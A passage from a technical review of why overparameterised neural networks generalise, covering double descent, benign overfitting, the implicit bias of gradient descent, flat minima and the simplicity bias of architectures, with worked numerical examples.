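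This problem puts large models at a disadvantage, because every feature matters equally and a higher $g$ makes the task harder. In practice, a designer enlarges a model while the task stays the same. Hastie and colleagues cover this case by hiding some of the relevant features from the learner. The hidden features' contribution to the target then acts as extra noise, which shrinks with each feature the learner gains. If the signal is stronger than the noise and the hidden features matter enough, test error is lowest beyond the threshold. The same is true when each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few underlying quantities. Adding features then averages out the measurement errors, and test error keeps falling however many the learner adds.

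### When overfitting is harmless

In the table, memorising noise makes the learner's predictions worse because every direction in the data affects predictions equally. Suppose instead that a target depends on ten strong features with variance 1, and that the inputs also contain 100,000 irrelevant features with variance 0.0001 each. There are 1,000 training examples, and the noise variance is again 0.25.

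The weak features of each example form a vector with a squared length of about 10, and the vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The learner can therefore fit the noise in one target exactly by putting a little weight along that example's weak-feature vector, which hardly disturbs its fit to the others. A new input's vector is almost perpendicular to those of all the training examples, so the memorised noise barely changes the prediction. This noise adds about $0.25 \times 1{,}000/100{,}000 = 0.0025$ to the error, and estimating the ten strong weights from noisy data adds about as much again. The total error is about 0.005, even though the learner has fitted every noisy target exactly.

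The weak features act as a built-in ridge penalty. For the ten strong features, the minimum-norm fit is nearly the same as ridge regression with $\lambda = 10$, which shrinks their weights by about 1%. For overfitting to be harmless in this way, there must be far more weak directions than examples, so that the noise can spread out, but their total variance must be small enough that the penalty doesn't suppress the signal. According to Kubo and colleagues, Bartlett and others (2020) gave the general conditions for linear regression in terms of the data's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. The conditions involve the data as well as the learner, because the same learner would have missed most of the signal if the target had depended on the weak features.

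Researchers call such overfitting benign, and Lavie and colleagues distinguish it from two worse kinds. In benign overfitting, the model fits the noise exactly but is right almost everywhere else. In tempered overfitting, the model is roughly right, but the noise clearly makes it less accurate. In catastrophic overfitting, the model fits the training data and is wrong everywhere else, as at the peak of double descent. A spam filter that copies the label of the most similar stored message is a tempered case. If one stored label in ten is wrong at random, the filter will mislabel about one new message in ten, however many messages it stores. In the regression table, the error from noise at $g=2$ stays at 0.25 if features and examples increase together, so this overfitting is also tempered.

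It is unclear how far the linear account applies to trained networks. Hastie and colleagues note that the features in their model are given in advance, whereas a network learns its features from the data. One experiment suggests that low-variance directions matter in networks too. With 20% wrong labels, ResNet18's test error on CIFAR-10 normally peaks during training, but *When and how epochwise double descent happens* reports that the peak vanished when the experimenters kept at most the 100 directions in which the images vary most. This fits the idea that networks use low-variance detail to memorise noise, but it could also mean that they learn such detail at a different speed.

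### Removing the peak

Double descent describes how test error changes with model size, but it does not explain why large networks generalise, though people sometimes cite it as the reason. In linear regression, the second descent comes from choosing the exact fit with the smallest norm. When there are more features than examples, other exact fits have enormous weights, and a learner that chose one of those would predict terribly at any size. In the random-label experiment, too, size alone did not determine whether a network generalised.

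Lavie and colleagues used a small example to separate the effect of model size from that of the learner's preference for low-degree polynomials. They fitted three functions with sums of polynomials, varying the number of terms and the strength of the preference. Below the threshold, the number of terms mattered a great deal and the preference had no effect. Far above it, the number of terms hardly mattered, but the preference could raise or lower the error.

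The peak can also vanish while good generalisation remains. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with uncorrelated Gaussian features of equal variance and the best ridge penalty, more data never raises the expected test error. They prove the same for increasing the size of a model that works on random projections of the features. For the 500-feature problem above, the best penalty is $\lambda = p\sigma^2/r^2 = 125$ whatever the number of examples. In five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, choosing the best weight decay for each size removed most of the peak. The result does not hold for every problem, however. The paper gives a two-feature example, with one feature much noisier than the other, in which the error with the best penalty rises slightly, from below 8.157 to above 8.179, as the learner goes from one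 example to two.

Regularisation flattens the double-descent peak, and engineers usually stop training once held-out error stops improving. Belkin and colleagues suspect that these habits kept the peak hidden for so long. Early stopping removed it in most of Nakkiran and Kaplun's settings, though ResNets on CIFAR-100 still showed a peak as model size increased, even with the best stopping time. A network trained in these ways can generalise well without showing double descent, so an explanation of generalisation cannot depend on the peak.

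Double descent also does not mean that a larger model will necessarily do better. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the curve's shape depends on the noise, the strength of the signal, the features, the optimiser and the regularisation. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that theorists can derive the peak exactly in linear and similar models but still lack a complete account for deep networks.

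### From stored examples to stored features

Test error cannot reveal which parts a network uses. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, looked inside a network during double descent, using one small enough to draw. Its inputs were lists of 10,000 features, each of which was zero 99.9% of the time. The network had to squeeze each list into two numbers and then reconstruct it:

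$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Since $h$ has only two numbers, we can draw it as a point on a page, and each column of $W$ gives the position of one feature.

With few training examples, the features were scattered without order, but each example sat at its own corner of a regular polygon. The network had stored individual examples in superposition. With many examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely left out the other 9,995. In between, neither pattern was clean and test loss rose to a local peak. No labels were wrong, because the target was the input itself. The unavoidable error came from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers.

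The amount of data affects whether the network's parts are training examples or general features, as well as how well it performs. A researcher looking for general features in the memorising network would see only disorder, although the network has a tidy structure made of training examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose follow-up experiments appear with the paper, found that networks began to store general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, even when he varied how often features occurred. The pattern held less neatly for networks with more than two hidden numbers. Researchers can use this rough rule to predict before training whether a network will store examples or features, but not which five of the 10,000 equivalent features it will keep.

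The change in what the network stores may also matter more than the bump. Strong weight decay removed the bump entirely in versions with four hidden numbers, but Jermyn found that changing the weight decay did not alter how much data a network needed before it stored general features. In a comment on *Paper Superposition Memorization and Double Descent*, an online post about the work, one of its authors called the double descent "really just the cherry on the cake" and said the important result was the two ways of storing data.

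The pattern has also appeared in other small networks. Jermyn's replication showed the same stages, but general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000 and the bump was far higher. Nobody identified the cause of these differences. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each active ten times as often, and the change occurred with a tenth as much data. He also found double descent after adding a ReLU between the layers and after switching to the loss function that language models use.

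There is less evidence from real images. Chris Olah, a co-author of the original paper, measured how far each training image had its own direction in a 512-neuron network trained on MNIST. A few images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and these tended to be odd-looking digits that the network may have memorised as special cases. Jermyn's toy networks could similarly mix the two kinds of storage. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, the network stored that example and four general features instead of five general features.

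Kubo and colleagues compared the average activations for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class, such as frogs labelled "frog" and frogs labelled something else. As their networks memorised the wrong labels, the two averages grew apart, most in the layers nearest the output. The five-layer network separated the averages about as well as the seven-layer one but had no second descent, so separating memorised images from the rest was not enough to make the overfitting harmless.

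## The implicit bias of gradient descent

In linear regression, test error can fall again beyond the interpolation threshold because training finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. The training loss contains no term for the norm, so this bias comes from gradient descent itself and is called implicit. Theorists have worked out the implicit bias of gradient descent in several other simple models, and it depends on how the model's weights are arranged, where training starts, which loss is used and how large the steps are.

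### Why the smallest solution wins in linear regression

Suppose there are more weights than training examples. With inputs $x_i$, targets $y_i$ and half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_i (x_i\cdot w - y_i)\,x_i$$

Each step therefore adds some multiple of each training input to the weights. If training starts from zero, the weights are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Let $\hat w$ be the exact fit that training reaches. Any other exact fit is $\hat w + v$, where $x_i\cdot v = 0$ for every example because the predictions on the training data are the same. So $v$ is perpendicular to every training input, and hence to $\hat w$. By Pythagoras,

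$$\lVert\hat w + v\rVert^2 = \lVert\hat w\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2$$

and every other exact fit is longer than $\hat w$. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, give a version of this argument. From any other starting point, the same reasoning shows that gradient descent reaches the exact fit nearest to the start.

A linear model with two weights fits a single training example with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5 exactly when $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. The solutions include (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). If gradient descent starts from zero, every step is along the direction (1, 2), so training ends at (1, 2). The squared length of this solution is 5, compared with 6.25 for (0, 2.5) and 25 for (5, 0).

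### The same functions with different weights

Now write each weight as a difference of squares, $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and train the four new numbers instead. All four start at the same value $\alpha$, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ still start at zero. The model can represent exactly the same functions as before, and the loss is the same. But with very small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, the original weights now change at the rate

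$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = 4\,(5 - w_1 - 2w_2)\,x_i\,(u_i^2 + v_i^2)$$

The last factor is new. It grows with the weight, so a weight that gets ahead speeds up. Solving the equation gives

$$w_1 = 2\alpha^2\sinh z, \qquad w_2 = 2\alpha^2\sinh 2z$$

where $\sinh z = (e^z - e^{-z})/2$ and $z$ rises from zero until the model fits the example. When $\alpha$ is small, $w_1$ is close to $\alpha^2e^z$ and $w_2$ to $\alpha^2e^{2z}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the second weight has multiplied this starting scale by about 242 by the end of training, and the first by only about 16.

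| Starting value $\alpha$ | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 |

With large initial weights, training reaches the same solution as ordinary linear regression, which spreads the weight across both inputs. It approaches (0, 2.5), which uses only one input, when the initial weights are small.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, prove the general result. If gradient flow on this kind of model reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimises

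$$\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac z2$$

For a very large $\alpha$ this amounts to minimising the sum of the squared weights, and for a very small one it amounts to minimising the sum of their absolute values, which is 3 for (1, 2) and 2.5 for (0, 2.5). Woodworth and colleagues show that choosing the exact fit nearest to the starting point, measured in the new numbers, would minimise a different penalty, which approaches the sparse limit much faster as $\alpha$ shrinks.

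Whether the sparse preference helps depends on the data. If only $r$ of $d$ features matter, a small start needs roughly $r\log d$ examples to generalise well, while a large start needs a number proportional to $d$. If the true rule were $w = (1, 2)$, only the large start would be right.

Small starts also have a cost. The gradient vanishes when all the new weights are zero, so training takes a long time to get going from nearby. In this two-layer model, $\alpha$ may have to be exponentially small before the solution is nearly the sparsest one, although using cubes or higher powers, which corresponds to a deeper network, relaxes this considerably. Woodworth and colleagues found in experiments with deep nonlinear networks that standard starting values lie close to the border between the two kinds of behaviour. (On the large-start side, a network's internal features hardly change during training.)

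So "gradient descent prefers simple solutions" is incomplete as an explanation, because in this example gradient descent is biased towards two different kinds of simplicity for the same data and the same set of functions.

### Maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or, for more than two classes, cross-entropy. These losses can approach zero but never reach it. Once a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, making its weights larger always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and there is no smallest solution for training to find. But the predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weight vector, and that direction converges.

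Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that it converges to the direction with the maximum margin, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example. The theorem requires that some linear classifier separates the training data, that the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and that the step size is below a fixed limit. After $t$ steps the weights are

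$$w(t) = \hat w\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets.

An example with score $s$ contributes about $e^{-s}$ to the loss. Suppose two examples have scores of 1 and 2. When the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 20. If the two inputs have the same norm, the example closer to the boundary then contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as the other. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect its direction.

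Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. For almost all data sets, the distance to that direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound on the distance. The loss falls much faster, like $1/t$. The slow convergence may be why engineers often see test accuracy improve long after the training error has reached zero, and sometimes while the loss on held-out data is rising.

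*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* points out that, unlike with squared loss, the limiting direction here does not depend on the starting point or the step size. It does depend on the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a margin based on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and that adaptive methods such as Adam also have a different bias from gradient descent.

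Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend part of the result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. A ReLU network with no thresholds has this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training label is correct, a smoothed version of the normalised margin,

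$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f(\theta; x_i)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^L}$$

never decreases. Here each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1 and $f$ is the network's output. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for the best possible margin (the KKT conditions). That is weaker than the linear theorem, because a network can satisfy these conditions without having the largest margin. For ReLU networks the proof also covers only gradient flow, since their outputs are not smooth.

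When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, the normalised margin kept growing slowly after the networks had fitted the data. It grew much faster when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. The networks also became more robust to small changes in the images, which makes sense because the margin limits how close a training example can be to the decision boundary.

But a network that has memorised random labels also satisfies the conditions of the theorem. Its margin grows too, but it does no better than chance on new data. The tendency to increase the margin therefore cannot explain generalisation without an account of how large a margin the data allow.

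### Low rank and the dispute over norms

Matrix completion is a test case that is closer to a real network but still simple enough to analyse. A learner sees some entries of a matrix, which is a table of numbers, and has to predict the others. This is impossible without some assumption about the matrix, and the usual one is that it has low rank. The rows of a rank-1 matrix are all multiples of a single row. A matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such patterns, and its singular values are the strengths of those patterns.

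If a learner adjusts the unknown matrix $W$ directly, starting from zero, every missing entry stays at zero. It can instead write $W = W_2W_1$ and train both factors, as in a two-layer network with no ReLU. Gunasekar and colleagues tried a symmetric version on random measurements of 50-by-50 matrices. With 300 measurements of a rank-2 matrix, gradient descent from a start near zero recovered the matrix well, even though the factors were large enough to produce any rank. The solutions had a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They conjectured that with small enough steps and a start close enough to zero, gradient descent always finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They could prove this only when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result.

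Arora, Hu and colleagues doubted the conjecture in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). They used gradient descent on products of two, three or four matrices to fill in the missing entries of 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When they supplied many entries, all the products recovered the matrix, and so did minimising the nuclear norm. When they supplied few, gradient descent did better than minimising the nuclear norm, and products of three or four matrices did better than products of two. The gradient descent solutions had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-norm solutions but a lower effective rank, a smooth version of rank that counts weak patterns less.

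Their explanation is that with $N$ factors, each singular value changes at a speed proportional to its own size raised to the power $2 - 2/N$. If one pattern is 100 times as strong as another and the loss pushes equally on both, they grow at the same speed with a single matrix, but the stronger one grows 100 times as fast with two factors and about 464 times as fast with three. Larger individual weights had the same kind of advantage in the difference-of-squares example.

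Could some norm other than the nuclear norm describe the preference? Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled this with a 2-by-2 example in which the learner sees three entries and has to fill in the fourth:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every completion has rank 2, but the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as $x$ grows. At $x = 0$, where the nuclear norm is smallest, both singular values are 1. At $x = 100$ they are about 100.01 and 0.01. Razin and Cohen prove that, with probability at least one half over the random start, fitting the three entries by gradient flow sends $x$ towards infinity, so every norm grows without limit while the matrix approaches rank 1.

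This rules out norms as a general account of the implicit bias, but it also shows that a bias toward low rank can generalise poorly. Here the bias makes the learner fill in a missing entry with an ever larger number, which will be badly wrong unless the true entry is enormous.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, offer a replacement for the norm. They argue that gradient flow from a vanishingly small start behaves like a greedy procedure. It looks for the best matrix of rank 1, and if that does not fit the data, it adds one more pattern and tries again. They prove the equivalence under some assumptions, and use it to construct a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. When the learner sees the whole matrix, the procedure is easy to follow. From a start of size $\alpha$, a pattern of strength $\mu$ stays near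 zero until about time

$$\frac{1}{2\mu}\log\frac1\alpha$$

and then rises sharply to its full strength. A pattern of strength 4 therefore appears four times as early as one of strength 1.

Simon and colleagues report that depth, small initial weights, weight decay and noise from small training batches all strengthen this greedy bias in linear networks. They also note that nonlinear networks behave similarly, often learning simpler functions before more complicated ones. However, there is no agreed equivalent of rank for nonlinear networks.

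### Step size and the edge of stability

Most of these proofs assume infinitesimal steps. Real steps are large enough to add their own bias, which involves the curvature of the loss. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives).

Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 Sw^2$, so its sharpness is $S$. One gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta S)w$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $S = 19$, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.9, so $w$ switches sign every step but gets closer to the minimum at 0. With $S = 21$, each step multiplies $w$ by −1.1, so $w$ still switches sign but gets further away. The threshold between convergence and divergence is $S = 2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

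Surprisingly, engineers generally train networks close to that border. Simon and colleagues describe experiments by Jeremy Cohen and others (2021), who trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 using the whole training set for every step. Sharpness rose during training until it reached about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there, while the loss kept falling over the long run. Cohen and others named this regime the edge of stability.

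Training survives because real losses are not exactly quadratic. Suppose the weights jump between two points at a distance $a$ on either side of $\theta$, along the sharpest direction $d$. The average loss at the two points is approximately

$$\frac{L(\theta + ad) + L(\theta - ad)}{2} \approx L(\theta) + \frac{a^2}{2}S(\theta)$$

On average, then, gradient descent moves as if it were also lowering the sharpness. When sharpness rises above the border, the jumps grow, which strengthens the pull towards flatter regions until sharpness drops back and the jumps shrink again. Damian and others (2022) worked out this self-stabilisation in detail.

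In 2025, Cohen and others extended the idea to the whole course of training. According to Simon and colleagues, they split the movement of the weights into a smooth average path and oscillations around it. The smooth path follows gradient flow on the loss with a curvature penalty, and predictions based on it closely match training for several optimisers and realistic networks. This is the most precise account so far of an implicit bias in networks that people might use. It covers only full-batch training, whereas engineers normally use small batches, and nobody has yet explained why sharpness rises in realistic nonlinear networks.

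### Do flat minima generalise better?

If gradient descent avoids sharp regions and flat regions generalise better, the step size would partly explain why networks generalise. The second idea is much older than the first. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that a network should generalise better if its weights sit in a flat region, where small changes to them barely raise the training loss. Such weights need not be specified precisely, so the network is simple in that sense. Interest revived when Keskar and others (2016) reported that training on large batches led to sharper minima and worse test performance than training on small ones. On this account, the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima. But Arora and colleagues point out that training with little or no noise can also generalise well.

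Johannsen (2026) gives a small example of this kind of evidence in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. On standard image data, sharpness differed by a factor of 11.8 between small-batch and large-batch training, and test accuracy differed by 1.61 percentage points. The flatter solutions were more accurate, as expected, but batch size also affects other aspects of training, so the comparison cannot show that flatness caused the improvement.

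Dinh and others (2017) raised the more basic objection that sharpness can change when the function does not. Suppose a network with one ReLU neuron computes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, and is fitted to a single example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, so every setting with $ab = 1$ fits exactly. At any of these settings the sharpness is $a^2 + b^2$. It is 2 at $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and about 100 at $(10, 0.1)$, but the two networks give the same output for every possible input. In larger ReLU networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant can also change the sharpness without changing the function, so a sharp network can generalise exactly as well as a flat one.

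Gradient descent does not visit all these settings equally, which may answer the rescaling objection. With a step size of 0.1, for instance, it can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Measuring sharpness in a way that ignores rescaling could also answer the objection. But flatness would still not be a general explanation, because flat solutions can generalise badly. In the training data for the spam filter from the first section, links and prizes always appear together, so swapping the two inputs leaves the data unchanged. The link detector and the prize detector must therefore have exactly the same sharpness, with or without a correction for rescaling, even though only the prize detector generalises.

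Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, also cite Dinh and others, and three papers published since 2023, as evidence that flat solutions can generalise badly and sharp ones well. Flatness may still be useful for comparing similar networks trained on the same data, since rescaling and differences in the data then matter less. Wang and colleagues bound the test error of networks trained with weight decay by the sum of three terms, which depend on the data, how well training has fitted them, and how much the learned function varies between training points. The third term has a separate bound for each layer, which may help explain why some layers begin to generalise earlier than others.

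### Estimating the bias directly

Since the exact theorems cover so few networks, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure implicit bias from training itself. They assume that a trained network has minimised its loss $L$ plus some unknown penalty $R$. At a minimum of the sum, the two gradients must cancel:

$$-\nabla L(\hat\theta) = \nabla R(\hat\theta)$$

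The left side is easy to compute. The researcher then proposes a type of penalty, such as $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, and finds the $\lambda$ that makes the two sides match best. In a second version, the researcher looks for the penalty in the difference between the path training takes and the path the loss alone would give.

The method works where the answer is known. It recovered the penalties that the experimenters had added to deep ReLU networks, as long as these were neither very weak nor very strong. It also recovered a theoretical result by Barrett and Dherin, who had shown that gradient descent with steps of size $\eta$ roughly follows gradient flow on

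$$L(\theta) + \frac\eta4\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Another test used early stopping in linear regression with ten weights. In theory, stopping early acts like a quadratic penalty with 55 coefficients, too many to estimate from one trained model. The method recovered all 55 from ten models trained on different data sets. When the experimenters used only one model, they fitted a simplified penalty with ten coefficients. This penalty did not match the theoretical one, but retraining with it gave exactly the same weights, so reproducing a network does not establish which penalty produced it.

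The method was less successful on dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. Theory for linear models suggests that dropout acts like a penalty on squared weights. In classifiers trained on MNIST, a single penalty of this kind accounted for only a small part of the gradient, and networks retrained with the penalty did not match the test performance of the dropout networks.

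The method of Rudoler and colleagues also cannot detect a preference among solutions that fit equally well, which is the bias that the puzzle of generalisation began with. It can only measure forces that pull training away from the loss. In the two-weight example, gradient flow ends with a loss of exactly zero, so the left side of the matching equation is zero and the estimated penalty is zero too. The path doesn't reveal the preference either, because it follows the gradient of the loss throughout. But the choice between (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) still depends on the starting scale.

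### What gradient descent does to the parts

These biases act on the weights, so they can distinguish networks that behave identically. The prize detector and the mixed spam filter both give every message a score of ½ or −½. The squares of the prize detector's weights add up to 2.25, and those of the mixed filter add up to 13.25. The prize detector therefore has a much larger margin relative to the size of its weights. A preference for small weights or large margins would favour the readable filter here, although gradient descent might not find it from every starting point.

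The same preference favours the prize detector and the link detector equally, because their weights are equally small, but it favours a third filter over both. In this filter, one neuron responds equally to links and prizes, with incoming weights of about 0.595 each and an outgoing weight of about 0.84. The filter gives the same scores on the training data, and its squared weights add up to only about 1.66. It combines two features that never appear separately in the training data, and a new message that mentions only a prize lands exactly on the boundary. The bias has produced a simple part that does not distinguish links from prizes, although that distinction matters for new mail.

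When the bias is towards low rank, the natural candidates for components are the patterns that a linear network learns one after another, and a researcher could even predict their order. But these are patterns in the product of the layers and need not correspond to neurons. Gunasekar and colleagues observe that, in their symmetric version, the path of the product does not depend on how the starting matrix was split into factors. If we rotate the hidden layer, so that each neuron becomes a mixture of the old ones, the network will learn the same function at the same speed. Gradient descent therefore does not push the network towards one pattern per neuron. The difference-of-squares model looks easier to read only because its designer connected each pair of hidden units to a single input.

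ReLU networks do not allow such free rotations, so their neurons might line up with meaningful parts more often, but none of these theorems shows that they do. Networks found by other means, including random search, can also generalise, and the theorems do not show how much of the preference for simple functions depends on gradient descent.

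## Simplicity built into the architecture

Random search is far too slow to train a useful network, but it can show how much of the preference for simple functions exists without gradient descent. In a method called guess-and-check, an experimenter repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. This procedure does not select for simplicity, so if the networks it finds generalise about as well as trained ones, the preference must come mostly from the architecture. Chiang and others (2023) proposed that it does. Their volume hypothesis is that weight settings that fit the data and generalise well occupy far more of the weight space than those that fit the data but generalise poorly.

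### What random weights compute

Even when every weight setting is equally likely, some functions are more likely than others. For example, suppose a network computes $abx$, where the weights $a$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or 1. Five of the nine settings give the function that is always zero, two give $x$ and two give $-x$. The zero function is the most common because if either weight is zero, the other can take any value.

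Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the same effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU neurons and a yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. The network can express almost all of them. The experimenters drew up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to

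$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

On this curve, about 1% of all weight settings produce the most common function. If the curve holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

The common functions were all simple. In theory, the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute this in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which, like file compression, gives a low score to strings that repeat earlier patterns. They argue from information theory that any bias in the probabilities should obey

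$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the estimated complexity of the function, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, also showed that common functions were simple.

This bias depends on the labels, unlike the capacity measures that failed the random-label experiment. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that a network with random weights would fit 10,000 labelled images, and found that this probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they corrupted more of the labels.

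### How strong the bias has to be

There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that the probability of each function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$ in typical networks. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. A slightly weaker bias would not offset the greater number of complex functions. If the probability fell as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 100 would together be 32 times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

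To test whether the bias matters, they varied its strength. In networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU, a wider spread of random initial weights makes complex functions more common. They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the true function was simple, networks with an initial spread of 1 did much better than networks with a spread of 8. Even with a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. When the true function was very complex, both kinds of network did poorly. A wider spread also hurt performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

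Changing the spread of the initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts, which can alter its bias, as in the difference-of-squares model. But Mingard and colleagues roughly predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions from the random-weight probabilities and the data, without using gradient descent. The architecture and the spread of the weights therefore probably explain most of the difference in this small system.

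### Training compared with random sampling

If gradient descent were only a faster way of sampling the weight settings that fit, it would find each function about as often as guess-and-check does. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared these frequencies for individual functions in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons a million times to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images, and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label those images, but the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both training and guess-and-check. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for guess-and-check. Training and guess-and-check also agreed well for several other optimisers, data sets and architectures.

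However, guess-and-check could never fit 10,000 labels in practice, so the figures for random sampling come from a Gaussian process, a formula for the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) objects that this infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. The experiment still shows that training a fairly wide network gives much the same functions as the formula, but it doesn't show how well random networks of ordinary width generalise.

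### The counting argument

The spam filter from the first section shows why simple functions can take up so much of the weight space. Suppose each of its nine weights can be −1, 0, ½, 1 or 2. The prize detector fixes six of them, namely the first neuron's three incoming weights, both outgoing weights and the threshold. The second neuron's outgoing weight is zero, so its three incoming weights can be anything. This gives $5^3 = 125$ settings out of $5^9$, a share of one in 15,625. More generally, if fixing $k$ of a network's $N$ weights is enough to produce a function, and each weight has $q$ possible values, the function's share of all settings is at least

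$$\frac{q^{N-k}}{q^N} = q^{-k}$$

The total number of weights cancels out. The share may be larger, because other arrangements of the weights can produce the same function.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turn this into a guarantee for guess-and-check. They assume that a narrow network, called the teacher, produced the labels. If a random draw from a wider network matches the teacher's function with probability $p$, guess-and-check will on average stop within $1/p$ draws, because a match always fits the data. In effect, it chooses from about $1/p$ functions drawn before anyone looked at the data. The classical guarantee for a finite class then applies, with $1/p$ in place of the number of functions in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error is below $\varepsilon$ if the number of training examples exceeds

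$$\frac{\log(1/p) + 3\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{where}\quad \log(1/p) \le k\log q$$

The number of examples needed therefore grows with $k\log q$ and not with $N$, but $k$ itself grows slowly with the size of the network because the surplus neurons have to be switched off. For example, a network with 100 inputs, one layer of 1,000 neurons and no thresholds has 101,000 weights, each of which can take 16 possible values. Matching a teacher with 10 neurons means fixing the 1,000 incoming weights of 10 neurons and all 1,000 outgoing weights, so $k$ is 2,000. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 56,000 examples, compared with about 2.8 million if all 101,000 weights had to be fixed. Doubling the width adds 101,000 weights to the network but only 1,000 to $k$.

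### Continuous weights and wrong labels

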